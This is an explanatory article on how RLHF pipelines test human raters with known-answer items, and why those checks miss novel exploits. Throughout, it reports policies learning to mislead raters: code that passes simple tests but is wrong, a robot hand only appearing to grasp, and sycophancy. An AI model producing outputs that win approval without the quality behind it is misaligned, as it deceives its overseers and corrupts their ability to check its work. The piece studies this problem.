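# Why known-answer questions and rater calibration miss new exploits in AI training

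## What are raters asked to do, and what counts as an exploit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A company that builds a chatbot or coding assistant pays people, called raters (or annotators, labelers or contributors), to mark which outputs are good, and training then makes outputs of that kind more likely. Because the model ends up doing whatever the raters reward, developers check the raters too, often by mixing in tasks whose right answers they already know. These known-answer items are a sensible way to find raters who aren't paying attention, but they are much less useful against a flaw that the model picks up in training after the items were written.

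### The work

Developers turned to human judgment because nobody can write a formula for many of the things they want from a model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. For each choice, a person watched two short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. This took less than an hour of the person's time, while the policy (the model in training, which chooses the outputs) went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The person therefore saw only a small part of what the policy did, and training relied on an estimate of the person's judgment for the rest.

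With language models, the basic task is still comparison. A rater typically reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In some projects, raters instead score a single answer from 1 to 5. The method relies on people usually finding it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

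The work has since widened. A Chinese news feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer through two such jobs. On one, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. On the other, raters graded chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Mercor, the company that hired the writer, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to civil rights attorneys. Many raters are skilled and well paid, so cheap labor alone is not a safe explanation for the problems below.

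Some rating tasks have no right answer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison is often just the better of two, and both may be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that people also produce ratings without having a settled opinion, and that two raters can mean different things by a word like "helpful". A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will look consistent. This problem is real but separate from missed exploits. Known-answer items make sense only where an output can be right or wrong, as when raters judge whether a program meets its specification.

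### From judgments to training

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions rather than merely continue a text. From there the steps run in this order:

1. The policy answers a collection of prompts, usually with several answers to each.
2. Raters judge the answers.
3. A second model, the reward model, trains on those judgments until it predicts them reasonably well. Given any answer, it returns a single number.
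4. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

For comparisons, the usual way to train the reward model is to let the gap between two scores stand for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is

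$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the chance that a rater chooses A is one half, and it rises toward 1 as A's score increases relative to the other. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' actual choices. The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that raters' choices track it.

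No rater takes part in step 4. The policy can produce an enormous number of answers, and a reward model trained on raters' earlier judgments scores them all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that developers of production systems rarely go through the steps only once, and that they keep updating both the preference data and the reward model. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers judgments in weekly batches over six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration. Meta collected judgments for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers also try to collect judgments on outputs from the current model or a close relative, because models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it has seen. Raters therefore see newer outputs, but the policy keeps changing between batches without new judgments.

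### Approval without quality

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score it earns in training. Training optimizes the score, which approximates approval, and approval is only evidence of correctness. If there is a way to raise approval without making outputs more correct, the model can learn it during training.

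An exploit is a feature of outputs that wins approval without the quality that approval should track. A confident tone is an exploit if it gets raters to accept wrong answers, and length is one if raters mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Some features raise only the reward model's score. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model favors them, which a person would spot at once. The exploits that matter for rater checks are those that also work on people. Wen and colleagues argue that these are harder for training to reach, because the policy never observes the raters directly, and more harmful, because a rater who notices a fault can still reject the output.

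The natural measure of the damage is the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that a rater approves:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{bad outputs approved}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

This rate is measured only on bad outputs. A rater who approves everything has a rate of 100%. One who rejects everything has a rate of zero but is useless, so developers also need to know how often a rater rejects good outputs. The same definition applies to a verifier, an automatic checker such as a test suite that supplies the reward in place of a person. The rate depends as much on which bad outputs the rater sees as on the rater, and the policy determines which bad outputs those are.

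An exploit requires no intent on the model's part. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This can happen without a plan to deceive if some movements happen to look like a grasp from the camera's position, the person watching prefers them, and training makes them more common. Wen and colleagues call the behavior they study "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. The definition applies whether or not a model ever represents the rater as somebody to fool.

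### Three sources of bad labels

A bad label here means an approval of a wrong output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) discusses several causes of bad labels, three of which are directly relevant to rater checks.

Some bad ratings come from carelessness. Raters get tired or bored, and those paid a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry. Some have a chatbot do the work, even though the purpose is to collect human judgments. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report on the people who rate outputs for OpenAI, under a headline that accuses them of cheating with AI.

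Raters may also miss errors because they lack the skill for the task, even when they try. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Recruiting more skilled raters helps up to a point, which is presumably why developers now hire lawyers. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will keep helping, because the tasks get harder as the models improve.

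The remaining cause is an output that misleads a careful and skilled rater. It passes because it looks right in the places a competent person would check in the time available. The line between this and lack of skill is blurry. An expert with a free week might catch nearly anything, so "misled" means misled given the skill and time that the developer is paying for. The distinction is still useful because a test of the rater can reveal carelessness or lack of skill, whereas a misleading output can raise the false-positive rate without any change in the rater.

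Rater checks developed as a way to catch careless and unskilled workers. Early research on crowdsourced labels classified the workers themselves, as spammers, sloppy, incompetent, competent or diligent. Wen and colleagues screened for similar problems in their experiment. They hired 20 people to judge programs, had each of them evaluate 10 programs as practice, and dropped those who submitted chatbot-style answers or made blunders such as testing a program with input in the wrong format. Ten people remained. This is a reasonable way to remove people who won't or can't do the job, but it gives much less reason to expect the remaining ten to catch a kind of error that the practice programs did not contain.

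### What makes an exploit novel

Raters are better at finding some flaws in outputs than others. An error type is a class of flaws that raters detect at a similar rate. A novel exploit is an exploit whose error type was not included in the checks when they were written.

Novelty in this sense depends on what the checks cover. A kind of bug that every textbook describes still counts as novel if none of the known-answer items include it. If they do include it, the bug isn't novel even in a program no one has seen before, since a rater who finds it in a test item should usually find it there too.

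The definition includes a date because known-answer items are based on the errors people know about when they write them, and the items stay the same until someone revises them. Meanwhile, each round of training moves the policy toward whatever raters have been approving. An error type that was rare in the policy's outputs when the items were written can become common a month later. Revision is possible. OpenAI dealt with the robot hand by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, but someone had to notice the trick first.

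### An example: rating programs

Suppose a developer is training a policy to write short programs. Each rater gets a description of a problem and a program that should solve it, and has ten minutes to decide whether the program is correct. The rater can read the code and run it on inputs of their own choosing. Mixed in with the real work are known-answer items, some of them wrong programs with one of four familiar kinds of bug:

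- the program reads past the end of a list and crashes
- a loop runs once too often or once too few
- the code ignores a condition stated in the problem
- the program prints its result in the wrong format

The raters are careful and know the programming language well. They find these bugs reliably.

After some rounds of training, the policy starts to write a different kind of wrong program, one that gives correct results on the few simple inputs raters usually try but fails on larger or stranger ones. The rater finds none of the usual mistakes in the code, runs two or three small tests, sees them pass, and approves the program.

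In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple, with no large numbers or complicated strings. Raters also tended to look first for code that would crash on an edge case. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated the raters' habits and rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. They later found wrong programs that passed every test a rater wrote, even though the policy had not been trained on those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the problem's full test suite. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to locate because the code was cleanly divided into parts. The trained policy's wrong programs were generally more tangled and contained fewer of the crash-prone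 lines that raters looked for first.

The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a serious objection to this experiment. It reports that the training code cut off the text of roughly 30 to 35% of the programming prompts. The code also limited the policy's answers to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may itself have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The example depends on that incentive and on raters who rely on a few simple tests, so it still holds even if the measured size of the effect is wrong.

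The raters still find the four familiar bugs in the known-answer items, so their scores stay high, and the developer passes their approvals of the new programs to the reward model as examples of correct code.

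## How do pipelines test their raters with known answers?

The requester, meaning the company or researcher who commissioned the work, sums up a rater's results on the known-answer items in a known-answer score, the share of these items that the rater gets right:

$$\text{known-answer score} = \frac{\text{known-answer items judged correctly}}{\text{all known-answer items judged}}$$

Known-answer questions are older than RLHF. They come from crowdsourcing, where requesters give small tasks to many strangers. Appen, a data-labeling company, calls them "test questions" and describes them as the most important quality control on its platform.

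### One rater's path through the checks

Before a new rater judges programs, a pipeline may give them a quiz made up entirely of known-answer items. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, used a typical format of ten items with a pass mark of about eight. Of the 33 crowd workers who took the quiz, 24 passed. There is some evidence that such quizzes work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, cites an experiment by Heer and Bostock in which qualification tests improved the results by screening out unprepared workers. It also cites work showing that a worker's first five tasks can be used to predict their long-term quality.

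Once the rater starts work, more known-answer items turn up unannounced among the real ones. Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings Quality Control* gives a default of one per page of work. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a system for people who transcribe, translate and extract facts from calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch contains 30 recordings, and doctors or other trusted staff have already annotated three of them. The worker annotates all 30 without knowing which three those are, and the software then compares the two sets of answers. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* described a denser mix for screening photos, with 5 known answers among 20 pictures. (Mechanical Turk was a marketplace for small online tasks. It shut down on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).)

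A verdict on a program either matches the key or doesn't, so it is easy to score. Longer answers need a rule for partial matches. Khan's system scores a transcript by how many character edits would turn it into the trusted version. It scores a translation by a model's estimate of whether it means the same thing as the trusted version.

The software updates the rater's score as they work, and the requester sets the minimum. In one job on CrowdFlower, the platform that later became Appen's, workers had to score above 70% to get in and were removed if they later fell below 70%. Those who stayed to the end averaged 87% on the known-answer items. The Mechanical Turk example required four out of five. Khan's minimums, which Khan calls "educated guesses", are 85% for transcripts and 90% for translations and extracted facts.

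Raters usually find out when they get a known-answer item wrong. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells requesters to write a reason for every answer, explaining why it is right and why the alternatives are wrong, and the platform shows this reason to anyone who misses the item. The rater can also contest the item as unfair. The feedback helps teach raters the task, which is useful when the instructions are long and they may have skimmed them. Requesters can turn the feedback off, in which case the rater never learns that the item was a test.

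A rater whose score drops below the minimum loses access to the job, and the platform usually discards their earlier work too. CrowdFlower treated all of a failed worker's answers as unreliable. Appen's *Quality Management* explains that the platform replaces them with answers from someone who has stayed above the minimum. Mechanical Turk could disregard the failed worker's answers and offer the same task to another person, up to a limit the requester set.

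A softer option is to keep everyone's answers but give more weight to the better scorers. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* works through a question that eight people answered. The platform adds up the scores of the people behind each answer and divides by the total for all eight:

$$\text{confidence in the leading answer} = \frac{4.4703}{7.2505} \approx 0.617$$

Since no score can be above 1, five people must have chosen the leading answer, and a plain vote would have given it 62.5%. The weighting hardly changes the result because all eight people have similar scores. It would matter more if the requester let weak raters stay in the job.

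Known-answer items measure a worker's accuracy, but they don't directly check the other 27 recordings in Khan's batch, which have no answer except the worker's. A reviewer has to accept each of these or send it back with written comments. This is practical with three workers, but expert review is expensive, as Daniel and colleagues point out, and a project with thousands of raters can usually review only a sample. For the rest, the requester relies on each worker's score on the known-answer items.

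### Where the right answers come from

Most known-answer items start as ordinary tasks that someone trusted has answered. On Appen's platform, the requester goes through real data, answering some rows and skipping others. In Khan's system, a recording becomes eligible once trusted people have written its transcript, translation and extracted facts, so the supply grows as the doctors work, without anyone keeping a list.

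The expert can put an error they haven't seen before in the key, but only if they notice it. The program in the earlier example handles small inputs but fails on large ones. If the expert tries only the same few simple inputs as everyone else, the key will list the program as correct, and a rater who finds the fault will lose points for it.

Requesters can also build items from consensus. Several raters answer the same task, and if enough of them agree, their answer becomes the key. Appen suggests that requesters who have trouble finding a balanced set of examples make test questions from rows that earned high confidence scores in a similar job. This produces many items cheaply, but the key will reflect an error in the work being rated only if most of the raters catch it.

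Software can produce known-answer items in bulk. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed "programmatic gold", which takes items known to be correct and automatically alters them to reproduce mistakes that workers have made before. In the programming project, a script could take a correct program and change one "less than" to "less than or equal to", so that a loop runs once too often. Nobody has to label the result because the script introduced the error, but someone should still check that the change matters, since some edits leave a program working. A single recorded mistake can yield thousands of items, and the requester can target whatever raters have been getting wrong.

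A script can only produce mistakes that someone has already seen and worked out how to reproduce. A script for off-by-one loops will keep producing off-by-one loops, however many items it generates. It won't produce a tangled program that passes every simple test unless its author has thought of that kind of program.

In a newer approach, a language model supplies the answer key. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project that matched phrases in car adverts to a list of standard features, had a model redo all 5,440 of its checking records and then scored 44 annotator accounts against the model's answers. This removes much of the expert's work, but an annotator's error still goes undetected if the model gives the same wrong answer.

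The rules for choosing items narrow the range further. Appen advises requesters to choose items that are hard enough to test people but easy enough for anyone following the instructions, and to skip rows that are too subjective or too difficult. If too many people miss and contest the items, the platform pauses the job so that the requester can review the most controversial ones. These rules are sensible because an item that most competent raters get wrong usually has a bad key or confusing instructions. But an item with an exploit that fools most competent raters would look much the same in the statistics. The requester can mark such an item as valid and keep it, but only if they already know that the key is right.

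### Screening in RLHF projects

*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists known-answer tasks among the usual ways to estimate the reliability of preference data. When a comparison has no objectively right answer, developers mostly use the judgments of researchers or experts as the answer key.

OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company chose its raters from contractors it found through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates went through four tests:

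- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or sexual content, in examples that the researchers had already labeled.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers measured how often these rankings matched their own.
- They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

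OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. The tests leaned toward sensitive content because the researchers were worried about it. The researchers graded the ranking test against their own judgments, so a candidate who caught a flaw they had missed would have scored lower for it.

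The right answer also depended on the instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A very helpful answer containing a false statement could win under the first instructions and lose under the second, so a known-answer item written for one phase could have been wrong for the other.

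*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's heavy screening with Anthropic's RLHF work from the same year. Anthropic banned a few raters whose work was very poor, but otherwise did not filter raters by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Its researchers hoped that a larger and more varied set of judgments would work about as well as a smaller set with more checking.

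Later projects have tended to use a quiz, hidden tests and audits in sequence. *PLLuM* (2025), which built a family of Polish language models, had candidates rate and rank 100 samples that experts had labeled, and admitted only those who agreed with the experts often enough. *MENLO* (2025), which collected judgments of how native-like model answers sound in 47 languages, kept testing after admission by comparing outside vendors' work with expert labels.

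*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from researchers at Meta, gives an unusually detailed account of how its raters were tested. The project paid 3,603 people in five countries $28 to $90 an hour for their preferences. It told them to go by their own opinion, so most comparisons had no right answer, and the known-answer items therefore tested attention. In one item, the request was for a high school science essay, and the four responses were an essay, a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise.

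These attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in a training phase that every rater had to complete. The project removed anyone who failed two or more. It also sorted raters into groups of 500 by country and language, and a group could start the main work only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests. Raters had to explain their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. In the main phase, the project asked for explanations on 28% of judgments and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI. In all, it removed more than 350 people.

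That is a serious effort, and it probably removed most raters who weren't reading. But telling an essay from a recipe doesn't show that a rater can tell a sound essay from a plausible one with a false claim in the middle. The project wanted opinions, so it didn't need to test for that skill, but a developer who wants to know whether programs work would need to, using much harder items.

It's difficult to say how typical any of this is. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers. The papers often reported how annotators were recruited, but frequently left out how they were trained, how disagreements were settled and how well the annotators agreed. Companies have less reason to publish such details about their commercial work.

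### Reviewers who look for AI use

Some of what is known about commercial pipelines comes from leaks. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and critiquing the replies. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is an exploit that OpenAI already knows about.

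A second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors. According to one document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some review the work of others, and a large part of that job is catching people who have a chatbot do their rating. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text and work that comes back suspiciously fast.

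The instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not to rely on a single clue. Reviewers may not use AI themselves or run AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. They also may not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Appen, by contrast, explains every missed item because it wants raters to learn the rule, whereas these reviewers are trying to catch people who already know the rule and break it.

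One contractor described AI use as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says it removes people as soon as it confirms a violation. The priority makes sense, but reviewers looking for AI use are checking where a judgment came from, so they won't catch a rater who does the work personally and carefully but approves a program that only looks correct.

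### What the checks do well

Known-answer items are very good at catching people who don't try. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they paid no attention to the answers and picked at random, or deliberately picked the worst one. Suppose someone guesses on items with two possible answers, with a pass mark of 80%. Their chance of getting at least $k$ of $n$ items right is

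$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

A rater who guesses has about a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five items right. At the same 80% pass mark, the chance falls to about 5% with ten items and 0.6% with twenty. A running score therefore catches nearly everyone who guesses, even if the entry quiz did not. Someone who always picks the worse answer should fail even sooner.

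Known-answer questions can be simple. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), which paid online workers to write model answers, added 3 screening questions to every 15 real ones. One screening question asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", and the filter accepted any answer containing "3" or "three". This is a poor measure of how well a person writes, but it's enough to drop people who type nonsense.

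A rater who gives the same answer every time is slightly harder to catch. If nine in ten known-answer programs are correct, someone who approves everything scores 90%. Appen advises using about as many items with the answer "yes" as with "no", which would lower that rater's score to about 50%. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how people judge the harmfulness of AI-generated images, used five attention checks and separately flagged raters who chose "not harmful" unusually often, because they might otherwise have passed. Reviewers then checked the flagged raters' work, including any comments that explained an odd answer, before deciding whether to discard it.

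The checks also catch people who are trying but have misread the instructions. In *Auto-Features*, annotators linked phrases from adverts to the matching features. One annotation linked "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. Two accounts habitually linked bundles of unrelated features. Their agreement with the model's key was 0.03 and 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, whereas human annotators typically reached 0.64 with each other. The two accounts had only 30 records between them, a very small sample, but the researchers read every one and confirmed that the annotators had misunderstood the task. The project's original rule had flagged nobody, because it also required poor agreement with other people and few records had a second human annotator.

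If many raters miss the same known-answer item, the instructions are probably at fault, and the requester can rewrite them. Finding such faults may be the most useful thing known-answer items do when raters are honest. It works because the requester knows what the instructions were supposed to mean.

Known-answer items can also show drift, a gradual change in how a rater judges, which can happen as people get tired or become more lenient. Because the correct answers don't change, a falling score on items of similar difficulty suggests that the rater has changed. The requester has to check recent scores as well as the overall average. In Khan's system, a worker can do two batches a day and so sees at most six hidden items daily. After ten weeks at 90%, a week at 60% would only lower the overall average to about 87%, still above the threshold for transcripts. Appen's *Test Question Creation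 Interface* warns that long-term raters come to recognize items that a requester reuses, so the items also need replacing from time to time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to remedy drift. It treats unusual outputs from a policy in training as a separate problem, and recommends addressing it by collecting new judgments during training and using prompts designed to provoke failures.

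## What does a high score on known-answer items prove?

A known-answer score supports a claim about other items only if they resemble the ones tested. High scores are common. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own answers, human raters averaged over 97% on attention checks, which were answers deliberately written to deserve a low rating. The project removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks and had others redo their work, which probably raised the average. Whether the 97% proves anything beyond attention depends on how many items the raters saw and which errors those items contained.

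### What sixty items can show

Suppose a rater in the programming example rejected all 60 wrong programs among the known-answer items. Their miss rate on the test, the share of wrong programs they approved, is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for surgeons in a similar position, whose operation has gone well for every patient so far. If something has not happened in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 60 programs, the upper limit on the rater's true miss rate is therefore about 5%.

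This "rule of three" comes from asking how bad the rater could be and still have a good chance of a perfect record. If the true miss rate is $m$ and each program is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in $n$ programs is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $m$ gives the exact limit, which also appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*:

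$$m_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit for 60 programs is 4.9%. A single miss would have raised it to about 7.7%. If half of the 60 items had been correct programs, only 30 would have tested for misses, and the limit would have been 9.5%. The limit applies to one rater, not to the best performers in a large pool. Among 1,000 raters who each miss 5% of errors, about 46 would catch all 60 wrong programs by luck.

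Rare errors are a bigger problem. Suppose the requester draws the 60 wrong programs at random from a large pool, and 1% of that pool has some particular kind of error. The chance that the test includes even one example is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 0.45$$

So the test probably leaves that error out. The requester would need about 300 wrong programs for a 95% chance of including it. Even then, one example makes little difference to the score, since a rater who misses only that item in a 60-item test still gets 98%. To show that a rater misses less than 5% of errors of this kind, the requester would need about 60 examples, which would take a random draw of around 6,000 wrong programs.

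The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Sixty programs that a script produced with the same edit are not, and they provide little more evidence than one. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, make the same independence assumption about annotation errors and warn that people who check annotations should choose their samples with this in mind.

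### How the mix of errors matters

The 5% limit therefore applies to the mix of errors in the test. To make this precise, sort the wrong programs into error types and number the types $k = 1, 2, \dots$ Let $m_k$ be the raters' miss rate on type $k$. Let $g_k$ be that type's share of the planted errors in the known-answer items, and $p_k$ its share of the real errors in the policy's wrong programs. The $g_k$ add up to 1, and so do the $p_k$. Then

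$$\text{miss rate on the checks} = \sum_k g_k m_k$$

$$\text{false-positive rate in training} = \sum_k p_k m_k$$

The $m_k$ represent the raters' ability and are the same in both sums. The two rates can still be far apart because the sums use different weights.

If the known-answer items include every error type, the requester can correct for this by measuring each $m_k$ separately and weighting it by that type's share of the policy's current errors. This takes more items, because sixty wrong programs split evenly among four types leave only 15 of each, and catching all 15 only shows that the miss rate for that type is below about 18%. The requester also has to know what has changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested a related correction on AI judges. It worked when the researchers constructed the change in the mix themselves but failed between naturally different subject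 areas. They attribute the failure to how they represented the text.

For a novel exploit, reweighting isn't possible at all. Its $g_k$ is zero, so the checks contain no information about its $m_k$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the exploit makes up a share $p_{\text{new}}$ of the policy's wrong programs, and raters miss a share $m_{\text{old}}$ of the rest. The checks can then only establish that

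$$(1-p_{\text{new}})\,m_{\text{old}} \;\le\; \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; (1-p_{\text{new}})\,m_{\text{old}} + p_{\text{new}}$$

The width of this range is $p_{\text{new}}$. Having raters judge more known-answer items of the old types improves the estimate of $m_{\text{old}}$ but does not change the width.

Take the programming example again, and suppose that raters miss 10% of the four familiar bugs but 90% of the programs that work only on simple inputs. At first the new kind makes up 2% of the policy's wrong programs, so the false-positive rate is

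$$0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.116$$

Training rewards the programs that raters approve, so the new kind's share can grow:

| New kind's share of wrong programs | Known-answer score on wrong programs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 12% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 75% | 90% | 70% |

These numbers are invented, but the last column can rise even if the raters stay just as careful. Including the new kind in the checks at its original 2% would barely help. The known-answer score would be 88% instead of 90%, and it would stay at 88% as the false-positive rate rose from 12% to 70%.

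However, the false-positive rate does not measure how often the policy is wrong. If wrong programs fell from 50 to 5 per 100 over the same period, the number that raters wrongly approve would fall from about 6 to about 3.5 per 100. The policy could be getting better overall even though most of its remaining errors get past the raters.

### The same pathologists with different patients

Doctors have long known about this problem. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use the term "spectrum effect" for the way a test's performance varies with the population being tested. A test developed on high-risk patients typically detects a smaller share of cases in a lower-risk group.

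In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) report how well the same two experienced pathologists detected the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. A DNA test served as the answer key. The pathologists detected 100 of the 104 infections it found in Portugal (96.2%), but only 63 of the 95 it found in Mozambique (66.3%).

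The likely reason is that more of the infections in Mozambique were light, with fewer bacteria to see. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had a mild infection, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. This evidence is indirect because the pathologists couldn't grade the infections they missed. The laboratories also ran the DNA test somewhat differently in the two countries. But Lunet and colleagues point out that if the test missed infections in Mozambique, the pathologists' true detection rate there would be even lower.

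Based on their scores on the Portuguese samples, these pathologists would have been expected to miss about 4% of infections in Mozambique, but they missed 34%. In the notation above, the $m_k$ for light and heavy infections may have been the same in both countries, with only the $p_k$ changing. No process had selected for infections that pathologists overlook, whereas a policy's errors go through something like that selection in training.

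### How many items are enough?

There is a mathematical literature on how many known-answer items to use. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, study workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker answers $\ell$ items, of which $k$ are control items, their name for known-answer items. More control items give a better measure of the worker but leave fewer answers to the real questions. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias, which is the same for every item, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The requester estimates each worker's bias from the control items, subtracts it, and averages the corrected answers. If $r$ workers answer each real item, the expected squared error is

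$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Raising $k$ shrinks the term in brackets but also lowers $r$, because each worker has less time for real items. The best balance is about $k = \sqrt{\ell}$, so a worker who answers 100 items should get around 10 control items.

The requester can often use fewer control items by estimating the biases and the answers together, because the workers' answers to the real items then also help to measure their biases. The best number is then about $\ell/\sqrt{n_t}$, where $n_t$ is the number of real items. With 10,000 real items and 100 answers per worker, one control item is enough. But this joint method is fragile. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated workers with biases that the statistical model left out, the method needed almost half of each worker's items to be controls, and it still did worse than the simpler method.

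They also tried the methods on real data, including 155 students' guesses at the prices of 80 household items. The students all tended to guess too low. The requester knows the true prices of the control items and can use them to correct a bias that everyone shares, which is an advantage over just comparing the students with each other. But the researchers split one pool of items at random into control and real items, so the two groups differed only by chance. If the students had guessed too low for household goods and too high for cars, a correction based on household goods would have made the car estimates worse.

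Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add the possibility that raters adjust their effort to the test. A company pays a bonus to raters who do well enough on $n$ golden questions, another name for known-answer items. If effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging a rater would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. But a more precise test also lets raters work out how little effort they need to pass. Allowing for this, the gap between what the company gets and what it would get if it could control effort directly shrinks only in proportion to

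$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

At this rate, going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts the gap by a little more than half. Paying raters by their average result closes the gap faster, at a rate of $1/n$, but gives the company less control over how much effort they put in.

The theory requires golden questions to have clear answers and to follow the same distribution as the real work. Raters who can recognize the golden questions can save their effort for those. The two requirements partly conflict, because the proposed method selects the comparisons on which a reward model has the highest confidence, and these are unlikely to be typical. An exploit on which the reward model has low confidence won't be selected. One that the model confidently ranks above a better response could be included with the wrong answer attached, unless an expert notices, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having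 experts filter the final set.

Both theories are useful for deciding how to measure bias or effort, but they assume representative items, so they don't cover the case where $g_k$ is zero.

### Does the score measure general ability?

The best argument for trusting a high score is that it reflects the rater's general abilities. Someone who rejects 60 out of 60 wrong programs is evidently paying attention and knows the programming language, and both should help them catch any kind of bug. Driving examiners reason similarly when they license someone to drive on every road after a test on a few streets.

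Liu, Cai and colleagues found some evidence that a couple of realistic golden questions can help identify better raters. They recruited 90 people to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. For half of them, two of the nine were golden questions that looked like the rest. Those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven, while those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. For the other half, the two golden questions openly stated which answer to pick, and the difference was smaller (90.3% versus 83.3%). All the comparisons came from the same dataset, though, and the researchers chose the other seven to have fairly clear answers too. The experiment therefore shows that performance carries over to similar items, which is much easier than carrying over to a new kind of error.

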